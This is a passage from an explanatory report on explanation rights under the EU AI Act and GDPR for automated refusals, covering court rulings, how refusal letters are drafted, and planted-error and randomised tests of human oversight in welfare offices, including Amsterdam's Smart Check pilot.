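artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the Act's general start date and lists the exceptions, which do not include Article 86. They do include Section 3 of Chapter III, which contains Article 26(11), so the duty to inform people starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and has applied since 2 August 2026. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave the same date in a consumer manual written before the Omnibus, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains no amendment to Article 86.

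A deployer could still object that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before December 2027, because Article 6, which makes those systems high-risk, is itself in the postponed part. That argument is fairly weak, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and lawmakers could easily have postponed Article 86 too.

The exemption for older systems in Article 111 is a more serious obstacle. In the wording that Eduverse reproduces, it exempts operators, who include deployers, from "this Regulation" as a whole. Every hiring or welfare system in use today predates December 2027, so on a literal reading none of their deployers owes an explanation yet. A public authority would owe one by August 2030, but a company might never owe one if it never changes its CV filter.

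A court could read the exemption more narrowly. Recital 39 of the Omnibus justifies it by citing the time providers need and mentions certification, but a welfare office can explain a refusal without redesigning a system. Still, the literal reading is hard to avoid, and no court seems to have ruled on it. For now, a claimant should probably request an explanation under both the AI Act and the GDPR.

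### The refused phone contract

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. When CK asked how the agency had reached this result, it sent her a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. This information suggested her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal. The agency refused to add anything, citing trade secrets.

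An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice instead required the agency to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because she must be able to understand the decision well enough to contest it. The system's complexity does not excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual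 explanation. She can use her general right of access under the same article to check the data.

Because of the word "actually", the agency must also explain any difference between the score CK received and the one that lost her the contract.

A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court rejected this because the interests must be weighed case by case. The authority or court may still withhold some of the information from CK.

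BEUC argues that the Court's standard should also apply to Article 86, since both provisions require something "meaningful" and exist so that people can use their other rights. The argument is persuasive on clarity, but the two rights cover different things.

| | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those based on an Annex III system's output, even if a person decides | Solely automated ones, including a score on which a lender draws strongly |
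| Who must explain | The deployer | The organisation responsible for processing the data, such as a credit agency |
| What it must explain | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The logic involved and the likely consequences |

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right. That may be true of credit scores. But in a welfare office where caseworkers take the decisions, the GDPR right may not apply, and Article 86 would then matter more.

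### Three letters about one refusal

In an invented case, a claimant earns €1,600 a month and the income limit for her household is €1,900. The system takes a figure of €2,150 from an old payslip, issued before her employer cut her hours, and recommends refusing housing benefit. The caseworker agrees. The office could send her any of these letters:

- Vague: "We have refused your application because you do not meet the income conditions. An automated system helped us to decide."
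- Technical: "The model estimated a 91% probability that you are ineligible (threshold: 75%). Baseline 40, income +46, household size +7, rent −2."
- Usable: "We refused your application because we calculated your income as €2,150 a month. The limit for your household is €1,900. Our figure comes from a payslip dated October 2025. An AI system read it and recommended refusal, and a caseworker agreed without checking newer payslips. With an income of €1,900 or less, you would have qualified. If our figure is wrong, please send a recent payslip to Ms Weber by 15 January or call her on the number below."

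The vague letter contains no figure that the claimant could compare with her own. She knows she earns €1,600, so she may conclude that the limit is lower. The technical letter shows that income mattered most, but it gives "+46" instead of the €2,150. Even the complete formula would not help her unless the office also sent the numbers it had used. With the usable letter, she can find the mistake in seconds, and someone who really earns €2,150 would be spared a pointless appeal.

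The office should fill in this letter from the values the system recorded at the time, not from reasons a language model writes afterwards.

Fraud scores are harder to explain this way. A letter that gives only the reason "Your claim resembles past fraud" contains no fact that the claimant could correct. If the letter adds that the system counted three changes of address, she can reply that two were corrections of a misspelt street name. But no letter about a single claim can show her that the system flags people like her too often.

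### Checking a letter against the law

A letter explaining a decision can have all the facts right and still lack a valid legal basis. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) tested whether software can detect this problem for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme.

OpenAI's o1, a language model, translated the regulations into logical rules, each with a reference to its source. Under one rule, a household is ineligible if its gross income exceeds the limit for its size. The model also translated the reason given in the agency's letter. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true at once, then checked the rules against the stated reason, the facts of the case and the outcome. When these conflicted, it identified the rules involved.

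The test used 50 appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The researchers created faulty versions by reversing the outcome but keeping the explanation. The solver distinguished sound from faulty explanations without error in four of the five areas and was right 90% of the time on student status. It was less reliable at identifying which rule a faulty explanation had broken. Its F1 score, which combines the share of the right rules it found with the share of the rules it named that were right, ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. If it always found the right income rule, a score of 0.51 would mean that it also named about two wrong ones each time.

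These faults were very easy to find. Reversing a refusal produces "your income is too high, so you are eligible", which any caseworker would notice. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla claim in the abstract that the method reveals violations even when an explanation looks reasonable to human readers, but they made all the faulty cases themselves, so the experiment does not support this. They acknowledge that formal rules cannot fully capture discretion and open legal standards, which would include most judgements about hardship.

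An office could still use such a check before it sends a letter, for example to catch a refusal that cites the limit for the wrong household size. If the check took its facts from the office's own file, it would not catch that the payslip was old, because refusing someone with an income of €2,150 is lawful. Only the claimant, or a caseworker who asks her, can supply the right figure.

### How a challenge should work

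When the claimant sends in her new payslip, the overseer learns a fact that neither the system nor the caseworker had. But Article 86 does not oblige the office to decide again. A complaint to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 may lead to an investigation of the system without changing the decision to refuse her claim. Her right to a new decision comes mainly from national appeal rules and, for some solely automated decisions, from the GDPR. Much therefore depends on how the office designs its own procedure.

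The letter should name a person who can open the file and has the authority to change the decision, rather than refer claimants to a chatbot that repeats the letter. Claimants should also be able to telephone or visit, since someone who struggled with the online application will probably struggle with an online appeal.

A correction has to replace the €2,150 in the record and trigger a new calculation. If staff only add a note to the file, the next automatic check will use the old figure and the office may refuse her again.

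The office should also suspend the effects of the decision where it can. This protects people while they wait for an outcome, but they may have to repay what they receive, as in one of the CalFresh hearings that Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla reproduce. On 30 June 2020, San Diego County told a man that it would stop his food benefits at the end of July because his income was above the limit. He requested a hearing six days later and therefore kept his benefits until the decision. At the hearing in September, he accepted the county's figures but explained that someone had told him unemployment benefit did not count as income. It did count, and the county won. He had already acknowledged that he might have to repay the benefits he received while waiting for the decision.

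A notice that listed the unemployment benefit as part of his income might have cleared up the misunderstanding in June. Suspending a decision while it is challenged protects people with a valid challenge from losing their food or home before anyone hears them. Those whose challenge fails can end up in debt, so the letter should warn of that risk. New applicants have no payment to continue, so an office would have to make a provisional one. In hiring, an employer could keep an interview slot open until the challenge is decided.

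Finally, the reviewer should be free to depart from the first output, and running the same system again on the same payslip does not count as a review. The reviewer should be someone other than the original caseworker, who may be as reluctant to revise a judgement as the veterinary radiologists were. She should read the claimant's evidence and form a view before she sees the AI's recommendation.

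### The burden on the claimant

Critics argue that individual rights put the burden on the people least able to carry it. A claimant has to read the letter, recognise the mistake, find the evidence and reply in time, perhaps while she is ill, in debt or working in a second language. Suppose an office wrongly refuses benefits to 100 families. If 60 read the letter closely, 36 of them recognise the mistake and 18 of those challenge it, 82 families remain without benefits even if the reviewer corrects every case she sees.

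CK's case supports the objection. She won a court order in October 2019, which became final. The City of Vienna refused to enforce it, saying Dun & Bradstreet had already given her enough information, although the agency had added nothing since the order. The dispute began over a contract for €10 a month, and more than five years after the order the Court of Justice was still answering questions about what the agency had to tell her. Few benefit claimants could keep a dispute going that long. But her persistence produced a ruling that helps everyone in the EU who receives an automated refusal, including people who will never go to court.

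An office can similarly use successful challenges to help people who did not challenge their refusals. If 9 of the 18 successful challenges involve old payslips, it can search all its refusals for payslips more than three months old and correct the mistakes. If old payslips caused 50 of the 100 wrongful refusals, the search would raise the number of corrected cases from 18 to 59, made up of those 50 and the 9 successful challenges on other grounds.

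Other organisations can also help to challenge AI systems. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain under Article 85, so a charity need not wait for a claimant. Article 77, as amended by the Omnibus, allows equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights to obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. But the right to an explanation of a particular refusal belongs to the affected person.

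BEUC wants guidelines that encourage deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. It also wants deployers that refuse to explain to have to give reasons within a short, fixed time, and consumers to have a clear way to complain once they have an explanation. Explaining decisions without a request would help most, because people could benefit from the right without knowing about it. However, guidelines cannot add duties to the Act, and a "right to obtain" an explanation suggests that the person has to ask. BEUC accepts that new legislation may be necessary.

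A welfare office already has the income figure, the limit and the date of the payslip, so it could print them in every refusal letter at very little cost. Challenges should not be the main safeguard, but abolishing them would leave wrong decisions in place and wrong payslips on file. The office should also not assume that people who don't challenge a refusal agree with it. If native speakers challenge 20% of their refusals and recent arrivals only 4%, the reason may simply be that fewer of the recent arrivals understood the letter.

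## Testing oversight before and during use

A welfare office that waits for claimants to challenge decisions learns only about the mistakes they notice and report. To find the others, it has to test its own oversight. Article 27 is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring such tests. Under it, certain deployers must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. They must describe the human oversight in the assessment, but they do not have to provide evidence that it works.

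### Who must make the assessment

*Article 27*, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, covers the systems in Annex III except those for critical infrastructure. According to Cyber Security 360's *DPIA, LIA e FRIA*, the article applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

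The welfare office and the bank therefore have to make an assessment. The supermarket chain does not, although a city council that bought the same CV filter would. This difference is hard to justify from the applicant's point of view, since she misses out on a job in both cases if she is wrongly rejected.

The assessment has to cover the following, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* summarises:

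- how the deployer will use the system, how often and for how long
- whom the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks to them
- how the deployer will carry out human oversight, following the provider's instructions for use
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

Under the third point, the housing benefit office could state that each caseworker has four minutes per file and can change a decision without a manager's signature. Under the fourth, it could name the person who handles a new payslip and set a deadline for the recalculation. But the wording of both points would arguably also allow the office to write only that "trained caseworkers review all outputs, and claimants may write to us".

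The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when something in it changes. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) describes the assessment as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting the form. Like Article 86, Article 27 is missing from the Act's list of provisions that carry fines, so penalties depend on national law.

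According to A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*, the European Parliament's 2023 version of the Act would also have required detailed plans for reducing the risks. An authority could have compared such a plan with what the office later did. The final Act only recommends consulting the affected groups.

Many deployers will already have done a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. Since the Omnibus, they may refer to the relevant parts of it or copy them into the new assessment. This saves work describing the data, but a data protection assessment is unlikely to show how many wrongful refusals the caseworkers catch.

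### The draft template

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to use for fundamental rights impact assessments. Its announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, explains that the questions follow the structure of Article 27(1) and that the Commission's AI Office wrote them with input from FRA. A draft explanatory notice covers who must make an assessment, when, and how this duty relates to the provider's. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. The Commission invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, and will turn the final version into an online tool. The duty to make an assessment begins on 2 December 2027.

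ENNHRI (2025), the network of national human rights institutions, asked for public consultation and for guidance alongside the template. The Commission has now provided both, at least formally. ENNHRI also wanted the template's methods and benchmarks to be based on human rights standards, and wanted assessors to have relevant expertise or get help.

How well an authority can judge oversight depends largely on whether the final questions cover results as well as measures. Article 27(1) requires only a description of how the deployer implements oversight. An authority that reads "two caseworkers check each refusal" cannot tell whether they find most of the mistakes or hardly any. If the deployer also reports that its caseworkers caught 60% of the errors in a test last March, the authority can question that result.

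### What an office should measure

The two basic measures are the error detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that overseers correct) and the wrongful override rate (the share of correct outputs that they change). The office should calculate both for each group of claimants, and also record the time spent on each case and the outcomes of challenges. Each of these measures can look good even when oversight is poor.

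| Measure | How it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|
| Error detection rate | A caseworker who overrides everything scores 100% |
| Wrongful override rate | A caseworker who overrides nothing scores a perfect 0% |
| Either rate by group | Equal rates can leave one group with far more errors |
| Time per case | An open file may mean careful reading or a coffee break |
| Outcomes of challenges | People who never challenge a decision do not appear |

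An overall detection rate can hide a gap between groups. Suppose 80% of the wrong outputs concern long-term residents and 20% concern recent arrivals. If caseworkers catch 64% of the errors about long-term residents and 44% of those about recent arrivals, their overall detection rate is 60%.

Outcomes can also be unfair when caseworkers catch errors at the same rate in each group. Suppose the system is wrong about 60 of 800 long-term residents and 40 of 200 recent arrivals, and caseworkers catch 60% of the errors in both groups. The remaining errors affect 24 long-term residents (3%) and 16 recent arrivals (8%). This gap arises because the system is wrong more often about recent arrivals, so the remedy is to improve the system.

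Very short review times are the most informative. If a caseworker closes a file containing nine pages of bank statements after 15 seconds, she did not read them. Longer review times are weak evidence of quality, and staff who know that the office measures time can leave files open to increase it.

A fall in the success rate of challenges may mean that the office is making fewer mistakes, or that its reviewers have become more reluctant to admit them.

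A more practical problem with the first two measures is that the office has to know which outputs were wrong, and in ordinary work it usually doesn't. It could ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of closed cases again without seeing the first decision, but this takes time and the experts will disagree about some files. The alternative is for the office to create the errors itself.

### Planted errors

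In a non-binding guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode into the system, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The deployer would use this mode before launch and in staff training, and analyse how staff respond. AESIA presents it as a way to meet the duty on automation bias in Article 14(4)(b).

One of AESIA's examples is a system that proposes amounts of aid for families. In forced error mode, it might propose an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right amount. The guide separately advises that systems record both what they proposed and what the person finally did, which is the information needed to score such a test.

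The guide does not specify how many errors to plant or what result is good enough. It also focuses on how people respond to wrong outputs. A caseworker who distrusts every output would do very well on the wrong ones, so the office should also count how many correct outputs she overrides in the same test.

The choice of errors matters just as much. An income of €21,500 a month on a housing benefit claim is easy to spot, and a test full of such errors would make caseworkers seem better at finding mistakes than they are. An outdated payslip is a better test because it looks normal. The best source is probably the office's own past mistakes, including those that successful challenges revealed. But a good result would then show only that caseworkers can find the kinds of error the office already knows about.

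To test whether caseworkers catch errors equally well for different groups of claimants, the office should plant the same error in two versions of a file that differ only in a characteristic such as the claimant's nationality, and randomly assign each caseworker one version. Otherwise, caseworkers may miss more errors in one group's files only because those errors are harder to find.

### How many planted errors a test needs

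Suppose the office plants 200 errors and its caseworkers catch 120, or 60%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.068,

or about 7 percentage points. The true detection rate is therefore likely to be somewhere between 53% and 67%. That is precise enough to show that caseworkers miss many errors, but too imprecise to show that a new screen has raised the rate from 60% to 63%.

The calculation treats the 200 results as independent, which they rarely are. If ten caseworkers each review 20 of the errors, one very careless person affects 20 results. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of errors per person and *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. With *m* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.1, the factor is 2.9 and the margin grows to about 12 points. The office would get a more precise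 estimate by having 40 caseworkers review five errors each.

Comparing two groups takes more errors. Suppose caseworkers catch 60% of the errors about long-term residents and 50% of those about recent arrivals. For an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of planted errors needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384.

That is nearly 400 per group, again assuming independent results. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about four times as many. A finding of "no significant difference" in a small test is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment, and an office should report the margin along with the result.

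The planted errors also have to be mixed with correct outputs. If one file in ten contains an error, 768 errors require 7,680 files. At four minutes each, reviewing them would take 512 hours, close to a third of one person's working year. Planting an error in every second file would cut this to about 100 hours, but caseworkers would soon expect errors and check more carefully than they normally do.

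### Keeping planted errors away from real claimants

AESIA wants the forced error mode to work only in test environments, because an error planted in live use could lead to a wrong decision. For example, if a caseworker misses a false refusal planted in a live claim, a family may lose its rent money.

The office can run tests on a copy of the software that isn't connected to payments or letters, so that tests don't trigger real ones. It can fill the copy with invented claims, or with closed files stripped of names and other identifying details. It should also keep the test results out of the data the provider later uses to retrain the system.

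The drawback of a separate test environment is that everybody knows it is a test. Airport security partly solves this problem with scanners that sometimes add the image of a fictitious weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tell the screener straight after the answer that the weapon was not there. A welfare office could put a few invented claimants into the normal queue. The software would have to block every letter and payment for those claims, and reveal the error as soon as the caseworker had decided. This goes beyond what AESIA recommends. It would be reckless without a reliable block, and altering a real person's file would be indefensible even with one.

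Invented claims can still affect real people indirectly. They take up time that caseworkers would have spent on real files, and a caseworker who has just missed three planted errors may start to override correct outputs. The office should therefore monitor the wrongful override rate after each test. It should also tell staff in advance that tests take place. It should use the results to improve the workflow before it considers using them against individuals, because caseworkers who fear for their jobs will try to identify the test files.

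### Randomised trials and silent trials

Planting errors tests whether people notice mistakes, but an office needs a randomised trial to find out whether claimants are better off with the system than without it. In one such trial, in Dane County, the judge saw the tool's recommendation in a random half of the cases.

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases, but the caseworkers who decide them do not see its output. The office then compares the output with the caseworkers' decisions and with later events. This is the safest way to find out how often the system is wrong on current claims. However, it does not test oversight, because the caseworkers have no output to check.

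| Test | What it measures | Main weakness | Risk to affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The system's errors on current cases | Leaves out how people respond to the output | Very low |
| Planted errors | Whether overseers catch known kinds of error | Staff may behave differently in a test | Low in a separate environment |
| Randomised trial | Whether decisions improve with the system | Needs many cases and reliable outcomes | Real, since outputs affect live decisions |

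Randomised trials need the most cases. If a system reduced wrongful decisions from 5% to 4%, the office would need about 6,700 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. Somebody would also have to establish the correct decision for every claim.

It makes sense to run a silent trial first, then plant errors, and run a randomised trial only if the system and its overseers have passed both tests. An office can also combine methods by randomly assigning each caseworker to one of two versions of the screen and planting the same errors in both. This would be a fairly cheap way to test, for example, whether caseworkers catch more errors if they record their own judgement before seeing the output.

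### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare system on real applicants and then abandoned it. A joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw made the case widely known in June 2025.

The city built Smart Check to select welfare applications to investigate for possible errors or fraud. Officials would still carry out the investigations. Smart Check used 15 characteristics of an applicant and left out nationality, gender and age. It was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so staff could see what had raised a score. This design addressed two faults of the childcare benefits model, which used citizenship and did not show caseworkers its indicators.

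Amsterdam also tested the model for bias, brought in outside experts and consulted the Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients. The council opposed the project. The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, even though it did not use nationality. The city gave some training cases more weight and others less, and the gap narrowed in tests on past data.

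In 2023 the city ran a pilot on new applications for about three months. This time the bias changed direction, and Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. According to the investigation, it also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did but was no better at finding applications with problems. The city ended the project later that year.

Some of the reversal may have been chance, since a three-month pilot leaves few people in each group. But there is little reason to use a system that flags more people and is no better than the caseworkers, even if its bias is uncertain. The pilot also shows why an office should not rely on tests with old files, which had suggested that the city had largely solved the problem.

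Planted errors would not have revealed this bias, because they test the overseers and the fault was in how the model selected applicants. A silent trial could have revealed at least part of it before any applicant was investigated because of Smart Check. The city could have compared the flags by group and checked them against the results of investigations that caseworkers had started anyway. But it would have had to investigate the other flagged applicants to learn how many of them were wrongly flagged.

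Amsterdam found Smart Check's problems before adopting it rather than afterwards. The city could stop fairly easily because its welfare department did not yet depend on the system. Critics can point out that it had still spent years and hundreds of thousands of euros on the project.

### Whether tests should be mandatory

Amsterdam ran its pilot voluntarily, but an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, argued that the law should make such testing mandatory. It argued that the Act assumes people can oversee a well-designed system, although in many applications they fail. The piece cited an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It therefore proposed randomised trials of oversight as part of the conformity assessment for high-risk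 systems, and argued that nobody should use a system in its tested form if oversight could not prevent its biases.

The adopted Act contains no such requirement, but the case for tests has, if anything, grown stronger. In December 2025, FRA reported that many providers rely on human oversight to reduce risks, and that current approaches to reducing risks have not been shown to work.

The first objection is that testing takes too much staff time, and this is a serious problem for small deployers. A town with 300 housing benefit claims a year cannot spare 512 hours for a test, and it has too few caseworkers to produce a reliable result. But many towns use the same products. They could share a set of planted errors and pool the results, or the provider could run the main test with caseworkers from several towns, and each town would then run only a short one. Requiring a full randomised trial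 for every system, as the opinion piece proposed, would be much harder to defend, because planted errors can show with less work that oversight is failing.

The other objection is that tests are unrealistic. People who know they are being watched pay more attention, and planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Both problems make the results too favourable, so a good result proves little. But if caseworkers catch only 20% of the errors when they know somebody is counting, they are unlikely to catch more when they are busy and nobody is. A mandatory test would therefore work better for rejecting bad arrangements than for certifying good ones.

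Member states may be able to require oversight tests without waiting for the EU. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public-sector deployers, so national authorities may examine effects on fundamental rights more strictly before a system goes into use. But it treats the Act's provider duties as fully harmonised, which would leave member states little room to add tests for providers. On this reading, a country could require its welfare offices to test staff with planted errors before launch and report the detection rate with the impact assessment. The same law could cover a city council that uses a CV filter, but the argument would not extend to a supermarket chain using one, because it concerns only public-sector deployers.
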